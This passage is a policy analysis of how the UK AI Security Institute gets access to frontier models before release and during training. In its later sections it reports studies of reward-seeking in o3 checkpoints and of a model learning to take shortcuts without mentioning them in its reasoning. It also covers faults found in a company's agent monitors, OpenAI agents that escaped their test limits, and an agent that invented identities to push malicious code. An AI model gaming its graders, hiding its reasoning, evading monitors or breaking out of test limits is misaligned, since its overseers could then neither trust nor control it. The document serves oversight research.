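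Both organisations described the relationship more fully on the day of publication. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models, and was now broadening the partnership from testing to research. They wrote that what the company shared would include "proprietary models, data and ideas". The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also mentions earlier work on testing, but lists only "data and ideas" in describing what the new research memorandum will enable. The difference may just be loose drafting, but models matter most here, and only Google DeepMind, which would have to supply them, included them in its list.

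Only descriptions of Microsoft's agreement appear to be public. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces new agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), including "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models". Microsoft's more detailed account of the UK agreement covers research into evaluation methods, safeguards, and how conversational systems affect people in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers the same research topics and doesn't mention access to models.

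| Developer | Access to models | Testing of the developer's models | When access begins | Research | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Existing collaboration on capabilities and risks continues | Voluntary, not legally binding |
| OpenAI (July 2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Possible safety research and information sharing | Voluntary, not legally binding |
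| Google DeepMind (December 2025) | "Priority technical access" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Joint work on safety, security and resilience | Voluntary, not legally binding; lasts 36 months |
| Microsoft (May 2026), from announcements only | Implied by testing | "Collaborative work to test" models | Not mentioned | Evaluation methods, safeguards, effects on users | Not stated |

None of the three published memoranda mentions testing the developer's models, and none of the four arrangements has a public start date for access. All three memoranda state that they do not affect binding agreements. They therefore allow separate contracts on confidentiality or particular tests, and UK AISI may well have some, but this doesn't show that any contract obliges a developer to hand over a model. UK AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations".

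The White House's memorandum of understanding with Britain, known as the Technology Prosperity Deal, commits the two governments to advancing the partnership between their institutes. It mentions measurement, standards, a better understanding of advanced models and staff exchanges. In that passage, Washington does not commit to letting American companies share their models with UK AISI.

### What ministers have told Parliament

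Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has given the fullest official account of how the system works. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which British regulators could block an AI system before deployment. The uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records one example from Narayan, the legal conditions on automated decision-making. He said most other rules apply after release. When Chakrabarti compared this with medicines, which need approval before sale, Narayan pointed to UK AISI, which assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks. Britain therefore relies on developers' cooperation before release, rather than requiring approval as it does for medicines.

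Narayan was more specific in July, before what was then the Business and Trade Committee. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, argued that because UK AISI could not force companies to provide their models, it was not testing any of them. Narayan replied that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could evaluate closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Maynard asked whether he meant all of their models or some. According to the transcript in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan said he did not know about the first generation, but that UK AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" among the three companies' recent releases.

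This is a much stronger record than MPs could establish in 2024, when they were unsure whether the institute was seeing some developers' unreleased models. But the minister did not define "core", so the claim may leave out smaller models or models that a company keeps for its own staff. Outsiders also have no list to check the claim against. Narayan offered to send the committee more detail, whereas Michelle Donelan, as Technology Secretary in 2024, had declined to name any of the models tested.

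Narayan also told the committee that Britain got a first look at models "well before deployment". The documented cases suggest less time than that phrase implies. UK AISI had three working days with its snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and at most eight days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Maynard said that, more recently, UK AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, and that its results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only interim because the testing window had been so short. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and pointed to the companies' safety documents. The two accounts are compatible, since an institute can evaluate a model and still run out of time to finish the work or check the last changes.

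The minister called Britain's access a "very tenuous ability" that it had kept "as a result of capability, not statute". By capability he meant the expertise of UK AISI's staff, which gives developers a reason to cooperate. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained access before deployment through legislation, and he wanted to judge any change by whether it would preserve the access Britain already had. He did not rule out a law, and he accepted that Britain could not stop a model's release.

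Narayan said that none of the three companies is in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the company named in its memorandum is Google LLC of California. If the developers train their frontier models abroad, British officials can see a training run only with the developer's permission, and the host country's government may also want a say.

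In June 2026 the American government used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. At the July hearing the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models "in recent weeks". Narayan did not dispute this. He answered with a plan to secure computer chips from several suppliers and develop British strengths in selected areas. That might improve Britain's bargaining position over some years, but it would not give UK AISI access to the next model.

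### September 2026: Mythos 5.1 and the American request

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's system card, they are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to users it has vetted.

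About a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute. That may be too strong, given 2024 reports that UK AISI had been unable to test some unreleased models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that it was the first time for an Anthropic model.

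UK AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 from launch day, as any customer could. It is unclear whether the institute had seen that version earlier. Fable's safeguards make it harder to measure what the underlying model can do in biology and hacking, two of the areas that most concern the institute, so Mythos 5.1 was more useful for that purpose.

Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. In its launch announcement, the company said Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This suggests the restriction may have come from the government. According to the Financial Times, British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

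The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release "only last week". OpenAI had therefore allowed British testing at about the time another developer launched a major model without it. The European Union was in a weaker position than Britain had usually been. Its cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

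In a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the platform Hugging Face. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the ability to understand and control AI systems had to advance along with the systems. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

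The next day Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later refused to release documents about the American testing framework. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

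A senior American official gave security as the reason, telling Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, whoever has it first can repair those flaws first, and each additional organisation with access adds some risk of a leak. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

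If so, the policy was probably in place before 1 September and would explain Anthropic's decision. But Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed, and nobody has published the request or its date. It is also unclear why UK AISI was able to test GPT-6 Astra before release. American testers may have finished early enough for OpenAI to respect the order and still give UK AISI access before release, or the White House may have applied its policy less consistently than the official suggested.

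The policy changed within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the story gives no official reason for the change.

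The reported reversal allowed the companies to share models but did not require them to. In September, TNW had suggested that Anthropic's next frontier launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. That launch, of Mythos 5.2, came on 9 November, but it is unclear whether UK AISI tested the model beforehand. It is therefore safer to say that British access has been permitted since October than that it has resumed.

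### The cost of going second

Whether a request to let American testers go first is milder than a ban depends on how much time there is before release. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before its planned release. If CAISI spent a week each on biology and cyberattacks, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, and took them one after the other, UK AISI would have 16 days left. Under the timetable UK AISI set out in 2024, that is enough for its light and standard tests at their fastest, but not for its deepest ones. If the American review took all 30 days, UK AISI would get the model on release day.

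Going second could be worse for access during training. American officials have reportedly told developers to submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. If a company waits until then to approach the American government, and may approach Britain only after the American tests, UK AISI would get only the near-final model or the public product, not a checkpoint from the middle of training. Both the timing and the order come from press accounts of unpublished instructions, and the September request may have been meant only for finished models. But a policy mainly about the order of testing could rule out early British access without anyone intending it.

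### How much can an institute of volunteers rely on?

After the Mythos 5.1 decision, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and thought it was a loss for safety generally, because UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

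Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected this to continue. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it may see a British institute's early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". The American lawyer Preston Byrne instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, which suggests that the institute's access could become a bargaining chip in disputes unrelated to safety.

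The case for the present system is that it has mostly worked. UK AISI has tested many models under voluntary terms, including GPT-6 Astra in the same few weeks, and the American request apparently lasted only until October. Developers can also benefit from testing, which gives them a reason to keep sharing models even if nobody can force them to. In 2025, for example, OpenAI used UK AISI's findings to fix its safeguards. The quick reversal is also evidence against McBride's prediction, though weak evidence, since it is a single change of policy.

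UK AISI has "no teeth" in the sense that it can't insist on access, but it does have influence. Narayan told MPs on 8 July that the institute had evaluated every recent core model from the three companies. Less than eight weeks later that was no longer true, because the institute had not evaluated one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had broken no published promise, since its memorandum contains none about access. The exception was unfortunate because a powerful model with loosened safeguards for biology and hacking is close to the centre of what the British government set up the institute to examine.

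Press reports name OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies the White House approached, and neither has a public memorandum that mentions model access. The episode therefore didn't test the best British wording, Google DeepMind's promise of "priority technical access", and it is unknown whether DeepMind would have kept that promise if it had received the same request. The promise isn't legally binding either, so the company could have complied with Washington, and British ministers could have done little except complain.

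### Why earlier access is more fragile

Access before release has some outside support. The companies and governments involved have publicly endorsed it since the Bletchley summit, and ministers vouch for it in Parliament. Outsiders can also notice when it doesn't happen, because a model's launch is public. This allowed the Financial Times to report that UK AISI had not received access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch. If a developer stopped sharing checkpoints from the middle of training, no such event would reveal the change, and outsiders might never learn that it had shared them at all.

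The American security argument also becomes stronger the earlier a model leaves the company. If a British tester receives a capable checkpoint in March and the model is released in September, the tester has it for six months while American agencies may still be repairing the flaws it can find. A government that objected to sharing a nearly finished model would probably object to sharing an earlier checkpoint too. Developers have their own reasons for caution, since a checkpoint can reveal how quickly a model is improving and roughly when rivals should expect it.

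Developers do have reasons to allow early testing. It is more useful to them because they can still change the model, and it can take place quietly between technical staff who already know each other. UK AISI's snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 probably came from late post-training, and no published term required Anthropic to provide it. Research partnerships like the one with Google DeepMind might lead to more access of this kind, particularly to old checkpoints that no longer reveal much about a company's plans.

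So voluntary terms can allow access during training, and may already have done so, but Britain has no assurance of it. Public commitments supported UK AISI's access before release, and the minister could describe its record as complete. Yet the institute did not get that access for a major model, perhaps because of a request from the American government. No published promise covers access at an earlier stage, and a developer could end it without telling anyone outside the institute.

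## What could testers learn from a model still in training?

Access during training is harder to secure than access before release, so it needs to offer something that a test of the nearly finished model can't. It could give testers an earlier warning that a model is becoming dangerous, evidence of how a trait developed, and time to act before the developer's own staff start using the model.

### Earlier warning of a jump in ability

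Suppose a developer runs reinforcement learning from June to August and plans to release the model on 30 September. At the end of each month, an institute gives the latest checkpoint the same 40 hacking challenges, and the three checkpoints solve 8, 18 and 20 of them. The institute learns about the jump from 8 to 18 at the start of August, two months before release. If it had tested only a near-final model in mid-September, it would have found a score of roughly 20 with two weeks left. The extra six weeks would probably be enough for UK AISI's deepest tests. The developer could also use that time to strengthen its filters, and officials could warn the makers of software that the model might help to attack.

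The later rise from 18 to 20 puzzles would mean very little. It is a change of 5 percentage points, and the standard error in the institutes' 2024 tests with 40 puzzles was about 8 points. Frequent testing produces many small changes like this, and an institute that reacted to all of them would raise a lot of false alarms.

Getting a warning from pretraining is harder, because a checkpoint from that stage follows instructions unreliably and may fail a task it has the knowledge to do. Testers could first fine-tune the checkpoint themselves. In their January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on a tester's own data gives a more reliable upper limit on a model's abilities. Such fine-tuning requires grey-box access, so an institute would probably need deeper as well as earlier access to get a useful warning from pretraining. It would then be estimating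 what the developer's own post-training might later achieve.

### How reward-seeking grew in o3

Testers who find a bad habit in a finished model often can't tell where it came from, but comparing checkpoints can show when it appeared. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints to study what they call reward-seeking, where a model learns to aim for whatever its automated grader rewards instead of what its developer wants. Reinforcement learning might be expected to encourage this habit.

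Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because the grader and the developer usually want the same thing. If the grader rewards correct code, a reward-seeking model writes correct code, and so does a model that follows the developer's intentions. The researchers therefore had to separate the two, which they did in four steps:

1. They took a checkpoint and made two copies of it.
2. They fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.
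3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the task.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. A large gap meant that the model's behaviour depended heavily on what it took the grader to want.

The researchers could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and sided with the user.

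They applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures were 87% and 9% for a late checkpoint, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

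The gap is more informative than either rate alone. At the late checkpoint, the 87% rate was close to the rate before any fine-tuning. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, whichever side they said the grader was on.

The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations, which help show whether the trend is general, since a single task with about 300 attempts per condition would be thin evidence of that. In these evaluations, the documents described the grader disagreeing with users or developers about style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader,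 the results changed comparatively little over the training run, so it is less likely that the later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing information from documents.

Testing only the last checkpoint could have revealed the 78-point gap, but not that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning. The released o3 would have been a poor substitute for these checkpoints, because the checkpoints had no safety training. Testers also needed permission to fine-tune, which most outsiders don't get.

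OpenAI conducted the study with Apollo Research, an outside group. Apollo probably worked mostly with saved checkpoints, since the study also covers GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released after o3. Apollo may have seen some of the o3 checkpoints sooner, but the comparison didn't require it to be involved during the training run.

Testers with access to checkpoints could more easily tell when a trait grew than why it grew. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. To apply it to a commercial model, outsiders would presumably need records of the training episodes and their scores as well as the weights.

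### When training hides the evidence

Records of how a developer scored its model can also help testers judge whether to trust what the model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of getting a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem. The penalty could have taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts even if it kept taking them.

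Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

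As a rough calculation, suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 silent, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent. Someone who counted only suspicious words would conclude that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and about four times as many were silent.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, but it comes from one comparison between small runs, and the effect might be larger or smaller in a production model.

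Testers with access to only the final version could have found the silent shortcuts if they were able to compare the model's reasoning with its solutions. But they couldn't have shown that the shortcuts' share had more than tripled, or that the penalty was responsible. To show both, Google needed earlier versions or outputs, the record of what it had rewarded, and the comparison run. Google did the analysis itself, apparently after the run had ended, since it calls the run "existing". There is no sign that outsiders had access during the run.

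Similar mistakes can happen in the training of important models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a technical error at Anthropic made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. They warn that this could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. UK AISI's sabotage tests relied on reading such reasoning, so an institute would want to know about such an error before interpreting its results. The developer could tell the institute. An outsider with access during the run might also find the error early enough for the developer to correct the rewards, but only by examining how the developer scored the model, since questioning checkpoints for longer might never reveal it.

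### Before the model starts work inside the company

A developer's staff often start using a model weeks before its release. The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI occurred during testing, not a public launch. Testing for risks of this kind needs to happen before a capable model first gets access to the company's systems.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late for some of the most serious risks. For example, a misaligned model might start running without authorisation inside the company, or interfere with the training of its successor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add that AI agents inside a company may have fewer restrictions than public products, and may have access to model weights, safety tests and the means to start training runs. If an institute found a tendency towards sabotage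 before staff adopted the model, the developer could delay internal use or give the model fewer permissions, whereas the same finding after release could only limit further damage.

Earlier access to the model would address only part of this problem, because the danger also depends on how well the company monitors and restricts its agents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. According to the paper on embedded assessments, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. The monitors also missed calls that agents made to other agents. METR needed access to the company's systems to find these faults, but it could have found them whether or not a model was in training.

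Apollo is now trying to combine the two kinds of access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, in evaluations and in internal use. Apollo will look at whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether training encourages them to. The pilot shows that a developer considers some outside scrutiny during training practical, within agreed limits. Apollo is a private organisation, though, so a government institute might not get the same access.

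### Why early results can mislead

Unfinished models can perform badly for reasons unrelated to their underlying ability, as the early version of o1 did when it had trouble calling tools. Deeper access and more time make testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but earlier access may have the opposite effect unless testers have enough technical help to get the model working properly.

Later post-training can also make a correct result out of date. A tester who studied only the early o3 checkpoint would have found a gap of 16 points and might reasonably have concluded that reward-seeking was a minor problem. By the late checkpoint the gap was 78 points, which would have suggested a major one. Neither figure describes the model that customers received, because OpenAI had not given these checkpoints safety training. Officials who treated the 87% rate as a forecast for the public product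 could have badly overestimated its dishonesty.

A worrying early result still matters after safety training has improved the scores. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training might only teach a reward-seeking model what graders want in particular situations. The model would then score well in safety tests and still behave badly where it expected no grader. The early result would be a reason to test the final model specifically for this problem, though it couldn't show by itself that the problem had survived.

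### What repeated tests cost

Every extra test takes staff away from other work. Suppose an institute runs UK AISI's light tests, which take one to two weeks, on 12 new models a year. Testing each model once would take 12 to 24 team-weeks, and testing four checkpoints of each would take 48 to 96. Automation could reduce this considerably, but people would still have to adapt the tests to each checkpoint and investigate failures.

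Spreading the same effort over more checkpoints also makes each test shallower. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. Five three-day visits could be less useful than three uninterrupted weeks with one version.

Computing can be expensive too. When METR and Redwood Research examined the conduct of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, they planned two days on site and needed six. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model usage fees. A routine checkpoint test would normally cost much less, but searching training records for the origin of a trait might cost an institute closer to that amount.

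The developer's staff also have to prepare the checkpoint, answer technical questions and supervise access, possibly at the busiest point of a training run. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate with evaluators and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

### The risk of theft

Security is probably the strongest objection to early access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped the risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Their work drew on 39 experts and three workshops. The result is a matrix that compares six types of access, from sending queries to working with a model's internals, its training data or the computers that run it, with seven categories of risk:

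- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised passwords or other credentials
- access that persists

Each combination gets an indicative severity rating, which developers and evaluators can use to choose security measures.

The matrix classifies access by type, not by stage of training, so querying a checkpoint in March counts the same as querying the finished model in September. In the January paper, Charnock and colleagues likewise put checkpoints in the black-box category, and in the lowest of their three proposed levels of access for outside evaluators. By these measures, being able only to query an early checkpoint is no more intrusive than querying a near-final model.

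Early and repeated access still raises the risk, because it creates more opportunities for something to go wrong. As a rough illustration, if each handover had an independent 0.5% chance of leading to a serious leak, ten handovers would carry a risk of about 5%. A developer could instead leave one connection open for months, but a stolen password would then work for longer.

The matrix may not fit the two government institutes well. Hurel and colleagues considered private evaluators and independent researchers, but left out government regulators and law enforcement. An institute may have more secure buildings than a small research group, but foreign intelligence services may also be more interested in it. Google, which has an interest in limiting access, helped pay for the RUSI project, though the stated aim was to make outside evaluation easier to do securely.

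Testers could reduce some of these risks by working on the developer's premises, though they might then overhear conversations or learn methods they don't need to know. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest separating evaluators from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. These measures make theft and leaks less likely but add to the cost of each visit.

### Which questions need which kind of access?

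The two studies suggest that testers need access during training less often than its advocates might assume, and mostly when somebody could still act on what the testers find.

| Question | What testers need |
|---|---|
| What dangerous tasks can the released model do? | Near-final model |
| Do its safeguards stop misuse? | Near-final model with its planned safeguards |
| Does it sabotage work in simulated tests? | Near-final model, preferably with its reasoning visible |
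| When did an ability or habit appear? | Saved checkpoints |
| Did a particular reward cause it? | Saved checkpoints, training records and ideally a comparison run |
| Should the developer change or stop the current run? | Access during training |
| Should staff start using the model? | Access before internal use, which often means during training |

A near-final model is the best choice for questions about the product itself, because an early checkpoint could give the wrong answer in either direction. An institute with only a few weeks of staff time should probably spend most of it on near-final models.

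Saved checkpoints can show how a trait developed, and they also let researchers apply methods that didn't exist when the model was in training. Cheng notes that nobody knew at Gemini 3.1 Pro's release that it had strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, because the benchmark for measuring this did not yet exist. But testers who get access later are limited to the checkpoints the developer decides to keep and share. If the developer has deleted the version in which a habit first appeared, or the record of how it scored the model, testers can't recover that evidence.

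Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four safety claims that a developer should be able to make: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers, that strong tests found no such tendency, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. Testing a near-final model can support the claim about tests, but the claim about training requires records of what the developer rewarded, and the claim about internal use requires logs from inside the company. The claim about monitoring also depends partly on training records because, as Google's experiment showed, a model's reasoning can look cleaner while its behavior gets worse.

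In principle, an institute could gather nearly all of this evidence after training, if the developer kept it. But a saved checkpoint can't help a developer decide whether to stop a run that has already finished, or whether to give a model access to company systems it has been using for six weeks. To inform those decisions, an institute needs the checkpoint during training, or at least before internal use begins, with enough time to reach a conclusion.

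## Can voluntary terms secure access during training?

A voluntary agreement can give a safety institute access to a model during training if the developer is willing, but it can't guarantee that access, because the developer can refuse at any point in the training run. Careful drafting would make refusals easier to notice and perhaps rarer. A law could require access, but only if it applied to unfinished models, and most existing laws and proposals either don't or leave it unclear.

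### Permission and practice

A developer can open a training run to outsiders without a change in the law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they would help assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent. The evaluators had started work by November (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

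Amodei had private groups such as METR in mind, not government institutes. But if Anthropic can agree to this with METR, it could make the same agreement with CAISI or UK AISI, since the institutes' published terms don't prohibit it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, also mentions training. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and an independent auditor or evaluator should check whether those controls work. The auditor need not be a government institute and could check the controls without querying the model. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

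The institutes' own access is less well documented. The best-documented case is UK AISI's three days with a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, probably from late post-training. Voluntary cooperation therefore seems able to give an institute access during the last part of training, but it is unknown whether it has ever done so during pretraining.

### What a working agreement would have to settle

An agreement to provide access during training would need terms on at least seven points, and the public texts contain little on most of them.

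| Term | What it has to settle | Closest public wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which runs count, by computing used or capability passed | "Major new models" (2024 US memoranda), undefined |
| Notice | When the developer tells the institute that a run has begun | None known |
| Checkpoints | Which ones the developer shares, and which it keeps for later | None known |
| Access | Queries, fine-tuning or more, and for how long | Up to 30 days before release to partners (2026 US order) |
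| Security | Where testing takes place and what the model may connect to | Support for classified testing (2026 US agreements) |
| Publication | What the institute may reveal, and when | None known |
| Refusal | What happens if the developer declines | None known; the published UK memoranda are not binding |

The amount of computing a run will use is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer has to reserve chips beforehand and can estimate the total. But it is a poor guide to danger, because more efficient training can produce a stronger model with less computing, and a developer could split a run in two to keep each half below the threshold. A capability trigger, such as beating the previous best score on a hacking benchmark, tracks danger more closely but works only after someone has tested a checkpoint. An agreement could sensibly use both, with computing determining when the institute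 is told about a run and a jump in capability entitling it to test an extra checkpoint.

A developer saves many more checkpoints than an institute could test. If the developer chooses which to share, it may choose flattering ones, perhaps without meaning to, so it is safer to select them on a fixed schedule. The agreement should also require the developer to keep the scheduled checkpoints for some time after training ends.

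Developers would have good reason to insist on detailed security terms. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that UK AISI ran cyber tests on agents 122 times between 25 and 28 July and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Seventeen involved Claude Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. UK AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. A checkpoint from the middle of training may have had no safety training, so an agreement should specify whether testers may connect it to the internet and who monitors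 it if they do.

Agreements need separate rules for disclosing that an institute had access and for publishing what it found. An institute could keep its findings confidential for a year and still announce how many checkpoints it had received, which would let outsiders see whether the arrangement was working.

### An illustrative clause, and a developer that declines

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any agreement.

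> The Developer will give the Institute 14 days' notice before starting a training run that it expects to use more than 10²⁵ operations, including those from any earlier run that the new run builds on. It will save a checkpoint at each quarter of the planned run. Within seven days of saving each one, the Developer will let the Institute query and fine-tune the checkpoint on the Developer's servers for at least 21 days. It will keep each checkpoint for two years, whether or not the Institute has used it. If the Developer withholds access, it will give written reasons by the day access was due, and the Institute may disclose publicly that access was withheld.

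An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros. The European Union uses the same number as the threshold for its strictest rules on AI models.

Suppose a developer signs an agreement on these terms and starts a 120-day pretraining run. It saves the first scheduled checkpoint on day 30 and gives the institute access on day 37. The institute tests the checkpoint until day 58. The developer saves the second checkpoint on day 60. On day 67, when access is due, the developer declines to give it, citing a security review.

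The clause still lets the institute know that the run exists, see three weeks of results from an early checkpoint, and announce the refusal the same day. The developer must also keep the day-60 checkpoint, so researchers may be able to study it later.

But the institute can't make the developer open that checkpoint while the run continues. If ministers complain and the developer relents four weeks later, on day 95, a 21-day test ends on day 116. The developer then has four days of pretraining left to respond, although it could still adjust post-training. If it doesn't relent, it finishes the run as planned.

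Putting the clause in a binding contract would probably be of limited help. On day 67 the run has 53 days left, and a contested court case could easily take longer. Damages would be hard to calculate, because the institute would have lost information rather than money. A notice period for leaving the agreement might be more useful. If the contract required 90 days' notice and the developer gave it on day 60, its obligations would last until day 150, a month after pretraining ends. Under a non-binding memorandum, the developer could ignore the notice period too.

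The right to publish also has a weakness, because an institute that hopes to test the developer's next model may prefer to stay silent, and the developer knows this. With a regular public list of checkpoints due and received, the institute would not have to decide each time whether to speak up.

### The case for voluntary terms

Voluntary arrangements can change quickly and without a new law. CAISI's work with OpenAI began with evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 they added attacks on the security of OpenAI's products, which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as a new kind of collaboration. OpenAI also built custom versions of its systems for UK AISI in response to earlier test results.

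Regulators also revise their rules, as defenders of regulation can point out. After a public consultation, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) raised the computing threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose and left open the use of benchmarks instead. Even this fairly quick process took almost three months from the start of the consultation to publication, while OpenAI and UK AISI were meeting about once a week. Speed matters during training because a test may need to change before the next checkpoint arrives.

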